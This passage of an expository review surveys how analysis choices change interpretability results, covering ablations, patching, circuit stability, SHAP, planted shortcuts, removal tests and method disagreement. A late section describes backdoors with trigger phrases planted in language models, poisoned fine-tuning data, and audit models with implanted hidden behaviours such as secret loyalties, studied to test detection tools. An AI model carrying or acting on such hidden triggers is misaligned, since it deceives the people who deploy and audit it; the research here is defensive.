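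An edge carries a vector at every token position, so the analyst must also combine scores across positions and dimensions. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) sums over both and then averages over prompts, which lets opposite effects cancel. The sign of a score also matters when selecting edges. The published IOI circuit includes "negative name movers", heads that make the correct name less likely. Ranking edges by absolute score can keep these heads, while keeping only the most helpful edges leaves them out.

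Analysts also choose how to set the circuit's size. Syed and colleagues kept the top $k$ edges and tried every $k$, while the Mamba study searched for the smallest set that reached a target score. A stricter target produces a larger circuit from the same scores.

Some choices are easy to overlook. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that edge attribution patching was sensitive to the names in the IOI prompts, even though the names are irrelevant to the task. ACDC's circuits varied substantially with the order in which the algorithm visited the heads within each layer.

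### What to put in place of a component

To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still does the task. Zero ablation replaces activity with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a reference set, and resample ablation with activity from an altered prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component.

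Suppose a head's activity is 5 when the answer is "Mary" and 7 when it is "John", and the metric rises by 1 for each unit of activity. On a "Mary" prompt, zero ablation lowers the metric by 5, mean ablation raises it by 1, and resampling from a "John" prompt raises it by 2. Zero ablation removes everything the head contributes, including the part that is the same for all prompts, while mean ablation and resampling change only the part that varies between prompts.

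Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much such choices affect the scores of published circuits. They describe an ablation by its answers to six questions:

- How finely does the analyst divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons?
- Does the ablation apply to nodes, edges or whole paths?
- What value replaces the original activity?
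- Does it apply at every token position or only at some?
- Does it remove the original signal, or restore it in a run on an altered prompt?
- Does it apply to the circuit or to everything else?

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two gave the same six answers.

Miller and colleagues' main example is the IOI circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues published in 2023. Its faithfulness score is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues reported 87%, using mean ablation of nodes and leaving the circuit's heads intact only at the token positions the circuit specifies. With some other settings, Miller and colleagues obtained scores above 100%, meaning the ablated model favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Other settings gave scores below 0%, meaning the ablated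 model favoured the wrong name.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use resampled activity instead of the mean | Lower (significant only for nodes) |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Use prompts that name the giver first, not second | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage | Substantially higher |

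The choice in the last row can change the result even when the model and the ablation stay the same. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the ablated model's are 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, which here gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

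The circuit was originally described as a set of edges at particular token positions. Testing it in that form gave a median score well over 100%, not the reassuring 87%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit fails on some prompts.

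Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One completes argument names in Python documentation, and when they ablated edges, the circuit scored much better with mean ablation than with resampling. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, and its accuracy also fell sharply with resampling. Part of that drop comes from the test, because mean ablation of the whole model leaves it guessing, with about 33% accuracy, while resampling inserts activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and pushes accuracy to 0%. The researchers who found this circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find everything the task needs, so the low score doesn't refute their finding.

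The clearest case is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt of the same length. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, whereas resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge is unnecessary. Earlier researchers had judged three discovery algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, even though the algorithms used or approximated resampling, and none recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues adapted the two algorithms that had worked on nodes to work on edges, as the third already did. When they then used the resampling circuit as the correct answer, all three recovered it perfectly.

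They conclude that the ablation is part of the task's definition. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all should use zero ablation. Mean ablation suits the narrower question of how the model picks the right name, given that it will produce one.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds the same sensitivity in newer models. It used resampling to find circuits for the Python task. Under mean ablation, those circuits scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper suggests that the sensitivity grows with the share of edges ablated.

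*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a finding that depends on the ablation. Under resampling, circuit edges found on one band of inputs helped more on that band than on others, and this advantage was significant in every model (p ≤ 0.028). It was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence against the finding because the larger models had almost no accuracy left to compare. The mean-ablation result is harder to dismiss because the circuits kept an accuracy of 0.14 to 0.68 on the band they came from. However, the core set of edges used as the baseline for measuring the advantage still scored close to zero in the larger models under mean ablation.

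*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* trains a decomposition of the model to preserve the output under many ablations, including ones chosen to do the most damage, rather than relying on a single ablation.

### Noise, swaps and metrics

Patching also requires an altered prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways to make one. Token replacement swaps key words for similar ones, such as "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum". Gaussian noising adds large random numbers to the embeddings of the key words.

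One study corrupted prompts to GPT-2 XL with either noise or token replacement, then restored the original activity of the multilayer perceptrons, five layers at a time. It used 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits an influential 2022 claim that the model recalls facts in its early-to-middle layers. With token replacement, the peak hardly stood out. Across the study's settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

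Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks mechanisms as well as removing information. In the IOI circuit, heads called name movers copy the correct name, and on normal prompts they give it 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, they give the two names almost equal attention (0.26 and 0.21). But noise doesn't always make effects look more concentrated, since token replacement gave sharper peaks on some arithmetic tasks.

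The metric also changed which words mattered. For the factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens:

| Altered prompt | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the model processes the fact mainly at the last token of the subject. Three of the four combinations give ratios above 1, by very different margins, and the fourth gives a ratio below 1.

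Using probability as the metric can also lead analysts to miss components that harm performance. In the IOI experiment, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 after token replacement, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The cut-off for detecting a harmful head was a drop of 0.027. One of the negative name movers lowered the probability by 0.022, so it went undetected, although it was detectable with the logit difference.

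Restoring several layers together produces a sharper peak than restoring each one separately and adding up the effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak was 1.40 times as high for groups of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may work together, so an analyst can't attribute such a peak to the middle layer.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement and the logit difference where possible. They also suggest altering different words in turn. When they altered only the second mention of the giver's name, most techniques missed most of the three name movers. When they altered the first mention of both names, almost every technique found all three.

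### How much discovered circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change with the data and the settings. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, and completing a year with a later one. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no shared edges.

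In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. When edge attribution patching approximated the effects with gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The approximation therefore adds noise to effects that already differ from prompt to prompt.

For full circuits, they used a version of the shortcut that averages gradients between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does. The average overlap was:

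| What changed | All reported cases | The five cases common to all three |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled data | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The second column of figures leaves out verb agreement, which has no paraphrased prompts. Resampling the same data changed the circuits more than using new data did, which is odd. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples, but that may not fully explain the result. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the resampling runs and only 15% in the new-dataset runs, so something else may have differed between the two sets of runs.

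Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Of the eight cases they tabulate, only verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this criterion.

Changing the settings while keeping the data fixed had even larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama, seven configurations were compared with a "median" circuit. For the year task, this circuit had 28 edges and was found by summing scores and using mean ablation. Taking the median score and using patching instead produced a 10-edge circuit that shared three edges with it (an overlap of 0.086). On IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared edge.

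Circuit size accounts for some of this. A 10-edge circuit can't have an overlap of more than 0.36 with a 28-edge one, even if the larger circuit contains all 10 edges. But the two circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on 20% and 19% of inputs, so their error rates give almost no reason to prefer one. On IOI the error rates were 69% or more for every configuration, and none of those circuits explains the model's behaviour well.

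When Méloux and colleagues changed many settings at once in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits still used only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges. The most common edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, and 94 edges appeared in at least 30%. A claim about a few recurring edges could therefore remain true even when the exact circuit changes.

Some circuits are stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its search with three random seeds and different subsets of the data, and the circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. That test didn't vary the ablation or the metric. Méloux and colleagues tested only one family of methods on three simple tasks, and they counted every edge equally, however small its effect.

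### SHAP scores on sparse-autoencoder features

Many researchers now score learned features rather than heads. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs a model's internal vector by combining a few features from a large learned dictionary. These features are often easier to interpret than individual neurons.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attribution scores for such features predict what the features do. They used film reviews, GPT-2 small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features at layer 7. They trained two sentiment classifiers on the features at the last token, one linear and one a small neural network. They then explained the classifiers' outputs with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

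They measured actual effects by increasing one feature at a time (steering) and recording the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". They did this for 116 features, either at the last token only or at every token. Below, "importance" is the rank correlation between the sizes of scores and effects, and "direction" is the correlation with signs included. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

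| Classifier and method | Importance, last token | Importance, all tokens | Direction, last token | Direction, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, SHAP | 0.256* | 0.241* | −0.054 | 0.034 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.279* | 0.210 | −0.157 | −0.005 |
| Neural network, integrated gradients | 0.278* | 0.152 | −0.046 | 0.019 |

SHAP scores modestly predicted which features mattered but barely predicted which way they pushed the output. For the neural network, the importance result was significant only when steering was limited to the last token, the position that the scores describe. However, the change from 0.279 to 0.210 is small given that each correlation, with 116 features, has a standard error of roughly 0.09. The difference in significance is therefore not clear evidence that the correlations differ.

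Low agreement between the SHAP scores and the steering test is evidence against using the scores to infer what the features do in GPT-2. It doesn't necessarily mean that SHAP explained the classifiers badly, because the steering test measures GPT-2 itself, not the classifiers. The linear classifier's plain weights predicted direction much better than SHAP did, with a correlation of 0.410 for last-token steering.

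Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared SHAP scores for individual reviews with scores averaged over 2,000 reviews, this time by removing features. For the neural network, the individual scores predicted importance better in all 100 reviews they tested, with an average correlation of 0.345 compared with −0.223 for the averaged scores. But many of the features with high average scores were inactive in any given review, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. When the researchers counted only active features, the averaged scores predicted importance better, with a correlation of 0.371 compared with 0.077 for the individual scores.

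## Whether faithfulness tests can pick the right setting

An analyst facing this many options has a natural reply: run the settings through a test of faithfulness, keep the one that does best and drop the others. If that works, the number of defensible specifications hardly matters, because most of them will lose. The reply rests on four premises:

1. A test can measure how well attribution scores match what the model uses, without relying on another attribution method.
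2. The test has no open settings of its own that change the winner.
3. A setting that wins on the test also wins on the model and inputs under study.
4. The winning setting answers the question the analyst is asking.

### Planting a shortcut

Such a test is usually difficult because nobody knows which words a model used. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, got around this by inserting new tokens that appear nowhere else into training examples and setting each label according to those tokens. They took the examples from SST2 (film reviews of about 20 tokens), IMDB (reviews about ten times as long) and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They then added the altered examples to the original datasets, making each 20% larger.

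They planted three kinds of shortcut. In "single token", one token determines the label. In "token in context", that token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In "ordered pair", two tokens appear together and whichever comes first determines the label. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens alone into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that neither token reliably predicted the label by itself.

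Bastings and colleagues then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text in sequence, and checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test sets where every label followed from the planted tokens, accuracy was at least 99.7%. Models trained without the shortcuts got 50% on the same sets, which is chance, so the other words didn't help predict the labels. The planted tokens therefore belong at the top of the ranking, but these checks don't establish the order of the remaining words, which may still move the logit without changing the label.

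The measure was precision, the share of planted tokens that a method ranks at the top. With two planted tokens, a method that puts one of them in its top two scores 0.5. The table gives results for SST2 and averages of the published figures over all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The attribution target is the logit. LIME, the last method, fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many randomly masked copies of the text.

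| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | BERT, all nine | LSTM, ordered pair | LSTM, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input, sum | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, zero | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, mask (unknown token for the LSTM) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
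| Integrated gradients, padding | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| LIME, unknown token | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient had a precision of 0.99 or higher on seven of the nine combinations, and its lowest precision was 0.87. Replacing the norm with the mean lowered precision to around 0.4 on all nine. The L1 norm did as well as L2.

Taking the mean seems to have given the planted token a large score with an almost random sign. On the single-token shortcut in SST2, the mean ranked the token first in 41% of reviews, yet the token's average position was 12th. In the other 59%, its position must have averaged about 20th, which is near the bottom of the ranking for a typical review.

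Gradient times input may have done poorly on BERT because of where the gradient was taken. Soon after lookup, BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so making the vector 1% longer changes nothing. The summed score measures the effect of that lengthening. If Bastings and colleagues took gradients before the rescaling, every token's true score was close to zero and the ranking was mostly rounding error. The results for integrated gradients fit this explanation. With a zero baseline, it had the same precision as gradient times input on all nine combinations, whether the path had 100 or 1,000 steps and whether the target was the logit or the probability. This would happen if the output stayed constant along almost the whole path. If so, the test showed that the gradient was taken at an unsuitable point in the network, but an analyst could easily misread it as evidence against signed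 sums.

Bastings and colleagues also give an example without a planted answer, a film review containing the token "eastwood". For the same BERT classifier, "eastwood" scores highest of all tokens under the L2 norm of the gradient, lowest under gradient times input and LIME, and in the middle under integrated gradients. Only the L2 ranking could support a developer's suspicion that the classifier links actors' names to a sentiment.

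### An accuracy of 12%

At about the same time, Pouya Pezeshkpour and colleagues also planted single-token shortcuts in SST2, to test a way of finding dataset artefacts that combined attribution to words with attribution to training examples. Their gradient-based word attribution found the planted token only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues traced this low rate to the team's choice of reduction, which averaged each token's scores over the embedding dimensions, rather than to a general weakness of gradient methods.

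The explanation is probably right about the direction of the effect but may not account for all of it. With the mean, Bastings and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.41 on the single-token shortcut in SST2, about three times the other team's, and they didn't rerun the other team's experiment. The history of the setting also gives some reason to doubt that testing will settle the choice. Pezeshkpour's team used the mean because an earlier evaluation of attribution methods had used it, and they considered the L2 norm unsuitable because it discards the sign.

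### Whether the winner carries over

An analyst who chose a baseline for integrated gradients using the simplest test, a single token in short reviews, would pick padding, which did worst on average. On the ordered pair in the same reviews, padding scored 0.14, barely better than choosing two tokens at random. The mask baseline was best or tied for best in all eight combinations other than the simplest test.

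The L2 norm carried over much better, but only within BERT. In the LSTM, it found about half of the planted tokens on every two-token shortcut, and no single method was best in every case. In SST2, gradient times input did best on the ordered pair, and integrated gradients with an unknown-token baseline did best on the token in context. LIME narrowly led on the token in context in the longer reviews and the toxicity data. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. They used one trained model per condition, so the smaller gaps may not hold with a different random seed.

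Even when the important tokens are planted and therefore known, the choice of measure can change which aggregation looks better. For the LSTM and the ordered pair in the toxicity data, the mean had slightly higher precision than the L2 norm (0.60 against 0.56). But an analyst reading down the ranking would go through 21 tokens on average to find both planted tokens with the mean, and only 13 with the L2 norm.

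### Removal tests

Planting a shortcut requires training a new model, so it doesn't help with a model that already exists. Most papers therefore use removal tests like Zaman and Belinkov's. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls when the top-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency compares its confidence on those words alone with its confidence on the full text.

How many words the analyst removes, and what replaces them, can each change which method scores best. Suppose removing method A's top word lowers the model's confidence by 0.5 and removing its top two lowers it by 0.55, while the figures for method B are 0.3 and 0.7. A scores higher when one word is removed, but B scores higher when two are. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on how the test deletes tokens, and advises comparing methods only under identical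 perturbations.

The comparison is still biased when the perturbations are identical. If a comprehensiveness test removes one word and uses the same replacement and target as a removal method, it measures exactly what that method scores. No other method can then score higher on the test, and the result confirms only that the software works.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how loosely these scores are tied to explanations. They trained a second BERT model to recognise whether a text was complete, consisted only of top-scoring words, or had lost its top-scoring words. They then wrapped the original classifier in a rule. Complete texts went to the classifier as usual. For a text that had lost its top words, the wrapper reported zero confidence in the original label, and for top words alone it reported full confidence. On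 film reviews, with the top 10% of tokens as the explanation, comprehensiveness changed as follows:

| Explanation | Original classifier | Wrapped classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The predictions and explanations for complete reviews did not change, and the F1 score stayed at 92.4. Random words with the wrapper scored better than every real method without it, and attention went from the worst of the three real methods to the best. On a question-answering dataset, the score for integrated gradients rose from 0.03 to 0.73. Sufficiency had less room to rise on the film reviews because the classifier was already 86% confident on average when it saw only the top words.

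The wrapped classifier is a different system, and its confidence does collapse when those words are missing, so the high score is correct for that system. But the score describes behaviour on texts with words removed, which no user would submit, and an analyst learns nothing new from it about why the classifier labelled a complete review as it did. The experiment shows that a removal score can be high for reasons unconnected with the explanation, though it doesn't prove that ordinary comparisons go wrong, since an honest analyst doesn't build a wrapper. Tests on ordinary models are needed to find out whether removal scores are high for such reasons in practice.

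Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that the size of attribution scores affects the results of "soft" removal tests, which keep each token with a probability equal to its score. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The rankings are identical, but the test keeps 2.4 words on average for the first method and 0.6 for the second. On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores got 0.132 on soft sufficiency, while no established method got more than 0.089. The test kept 80 words on average with the random scores and about 20 with most of the gradient methods.

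Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. Random scores then ranked last on sufficiency, but no method ranked first on both models they tested. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. For one model, that lead depends on how the five datasets are combined. Grad-ELLM averaged 0.919 on that model and the runner-up 0.887, but scores on the BoolQ dataset ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, while no score on the other four exceeded 0.82. Averaged over only those four, Grad-ELLM scores 0.550 and ranks fourth, behind two methods at about 0.57 and one at 0.552.

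Researchers still use the uncorrected tests. Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA, their unsigned score, has the highest soft sufficiency and comprehensiveness for every model and task they tried. Those results alone don't show whether HETA ranks words better or just retains more of them. Their test on a curated set with distracting text is better evidence, because it compares the scores with the known location of the answer.

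The rule for replacing words can also change how a faithfulness test ranks attribution methods. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked methods under seven replacement rules, including their three rewriting models. For the fine-tuned Gemma-2b, all seven rules gave similar rankings. For the instruction-tuned version, only the three rewriting models agreed with each other, and erasing the words, masking them or blocking attention to them gave different rankings. On news articles, no method consistently beat random selection for the instruction-tuned model.

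Some researchers retrain the model on texts with words removed, so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar to it. Hsia and colleagues point out that the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of interventions and the model was trained on the altered inputs. Few existing models were trained on masked text, so for most models this definition rules out the common removal tests without showing which attribution setting to use.

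### Comparison with random networks

A different check is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment that showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of regions at once. The paper collects similar results from AI, in which attribution maps, probes and circuit searches give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

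Its proposed remedy is a significance test. The analyst chooses a measure of how good an explanation is, computes it for the trained network, and repeats the whole procedure on $B$ randomised copies. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies scoring at least as high}\}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

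The paper applies the test to probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors. Probes for sentiment in film reviews did far better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. The other layers may well contain that information too, since much of it is already in the word embeddings and random layers preserve it.

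Analysts must therefore also choose how to randomise the network. In an experiment on predicting the coordinates of places from their names, the paper kept the embeddings of a small language model and randomised only the layers above them. Randomising everything tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the embeddings tests whether the trained layers add anything to them. A result can pass one test and fail the other, and the paper recommends that researchers report which they used.

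Passing is also "a low bar", in the paper's words. The test can reject a setting that gives equally good results on random networks, but several incompatible settings may pass. The paper illustrates the problem with a tiny model in which components A and B each copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces the behaviour perfectly when the rest of the model is switched off. Preferring small circuits leaves a tie between A and B. More data won't settle the choice, but intervening on the full model will. Forcing A off in the full model leaves the output unchanged, which the circuit containing only A cannot reproduce. Forcing B off rules out the circuit containing only B in the same way.

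An attribution map for a random network can also be correct, since the network computes some function and the map can accurately show that function's gradient. The mistake is to conclude that the map shows something the network learned.

### Planted answers in larger models

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a more realistic clue, using actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts for GPT-2. One name was linked to good reviews and another to bad ones. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a shortcut, inserting the "bad" actor's name cut accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. The model relied partly on the name, as it might on a natural shortcut. They then compared how well three methods separated the planted name from a random one. Integrated gradients did worse than LIME and a new method based on attention heads. It made only a minor difference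 whether they took the maximum or the sum of the scores for a name's subtokens, though the better option varied with the method and the frequency of the shortcut. The new method had an advantage because they designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed these same shortcuts.

In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, researchers have mostly planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off, and tested whether training-data attribution could find the examples responsible. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) planted a backdoor that works only when the trigger appears in certain kinds of prompt. One gradient method, TracIn, scored 0.872 out of 1 at ranking the responsible examples when the target was the logit of the answer, and 0.481 when it was the loss on the response. Removing the top 10% of examples ranked with the answer logit cut the backdoor's success rate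 from 81% to about 5%, so the ranking had found examples that caused the behaviour. The overall trend was the same in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Validation worked as hoped here, with a large gap between targets that recurred across models and was supported by a separate causal check.

An earlier backdoor study would have led to a different choice. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and the established gradient-based methods were consistently bad at finding them. The paper's own method, which traces gradients through the model's internal representations, was almost perfect. The paper attributes the other methods' failures to how closely the poisoned examples resembled the clean ones. The two studies use different backdoors and compare different methods, so they don't contradict each other, but reading only one or the other would give an analyst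 a different view of gradient methods.

The right setting can also vary within one study. On the task with invented sorting rules, a document that stated the relevant rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 when Yu and colleagues used the usual cross-entropy loss, because irrelevant item names got the highest scores. The best number of tokens to keep was also larger on this task than on others, so an analyst who had tuned it on those other tasks would have set it too low.

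The answer planted in a test can be wrong or missing. *DATE-LM* (2025) points out that in earlier benchmarks for tracing facts, the correct documents often shared wording with the question, so simple word matching did well without measuring any influence on the model. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with implanted behaviours, such as secret loyalties, for testing auditing tools. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models using criteria fixed in advance, which required the behaviour to appear on more than half of the trigger prompts and clearly more often than in an unmodified model. Only 7 passed, so a tool that found nothing in the other 6 might have been right.

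### What a test can settle

Faithfulness tests are most useful for ruling out settings. Averaging raw gradients over BERT's dimensions failed on all nine planted shortcuts and did badly in Zaman and Belinkov's translation test, which works on a different principle. A multiverse analysis of BERT can therefore leave that setting out. The case for using the L2 norm on BERT is nearly as strong as the case against averaging, but only for claims about a few decisive tokens.

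Many claims don't meet that condition. On Llama-3.1-8B, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* found several methods competitive when the answer was in one short span, but all except the paper's own method did much worse on film reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words. The planted-token test resembles the short-span case. It also ignores direction, so a high score for the L2 norm on this test doesn't show that the norm is suitable for claims about which label a word supports.

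When the leading settings score similarly, or the tests disagree, the choice of setting depends on which test the analyst uses. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. An analyst who picks the test after seeing the attributions has as much freedom as before, but the result now looks validated. For example, someone who preferred the padding baseline for BERT could cite its precision of 0.79 on one shortcut, where it scored highest of the three baselines, and leave out the other eight.

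## When analyses conflict, and how a multiverse analysis counts it

Sometimes two defensible settings give different results and no faithfulness test rules out either. Whether the results conflict then depends on the estimand, the exact quantity an analyst wants to measure. The question "How important is the word 'refund'?" is too vague to specify an estimand. An analyst could instead ask, "How far does the gap between the two logits fall, on average over these 1,000 messages, when a mask token replaces 'refund'?" Two careful analysts with the same model and messages would get the same number for that question.

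### Three reasons why results differ

Two analysts with the same estimand may disagree because at least one of them estimated it inaccurately. For the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ from earlier, with input 2 and baseline 0, the exact integrated gradients score is 1. Suppose one analyst averages the slope at five points starting from the baseline (0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6). The slope is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the other two, so the score is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Another analyst uses five points ending at the input (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) and gets 0.8. These results conflict and both are wrong, but adding points moves both towards 1.

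Results can also differ because the analysts measured different things. For the product $x_1 x_2$, the scores were (1, 1) from one baseline and (2, 0) from another, and both are exact. More computation won't remove the difference, so the analyst has to decide which comparison the claim is about. Many of the reversals in earlier sections, including those between sums and norms, have the same cause.

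Several explanations can also fit the same behaviour equally well. For instance, two of the circuits that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found for completing years shared only three edges but matched the full model about equally often, so only a stricter test could separate them.

### How often explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, and looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

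Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only shared features that have the same rank in both lists, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. Suppose one method's top three words, in order, are "refund" (+), "slow" (+) and "unhelpfully" (+), and another's are "refund" (+), "unhelpfully" (−) and "was" (+). Feature agreement is 2/3, while rank agreement and sign agreement are both 1/3.

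They applied the measures to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The data were criminal defendants' records (the COMPAS dataset), loan applications, news sentences and photographs.

On COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but the comparison used the top five of only seven features. Any two such sets share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71. On the news sentences, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. Random rankings of a typical sentence would score about 0.02, so the methods agreed more than chance would predict, but a reader comparing two lists would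 see little agreement.

The results depended heavily on the unit of analysis. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs when both scored the same large segments. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Estimation error probably didn't cause most of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably. Different estimands explain the COMPAS results better. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, so their scores should differ. The split was less clear on the news sentences, where all the gradient methods correlated fairly well with one another.

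In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. When the two disagreed, participants picked KernelSHAP 67% of the time it appeared and gradient times input 7%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. The task didn't specify what quantity the explanation should measure, so participants could hardly have chosen a method on that basis.

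In the paper, 86% of responses described either arbitrary heuristics or no way of resolving disagreements. This figure is based on only 14 people who had met the problem at work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method and two used a faithfulness metric.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanation methods disagree when they train a model. This could make the explanations easier to use, but agreement between two methods doesn't show that either one answers the user's question.

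### An impossibility theorem and its conditions

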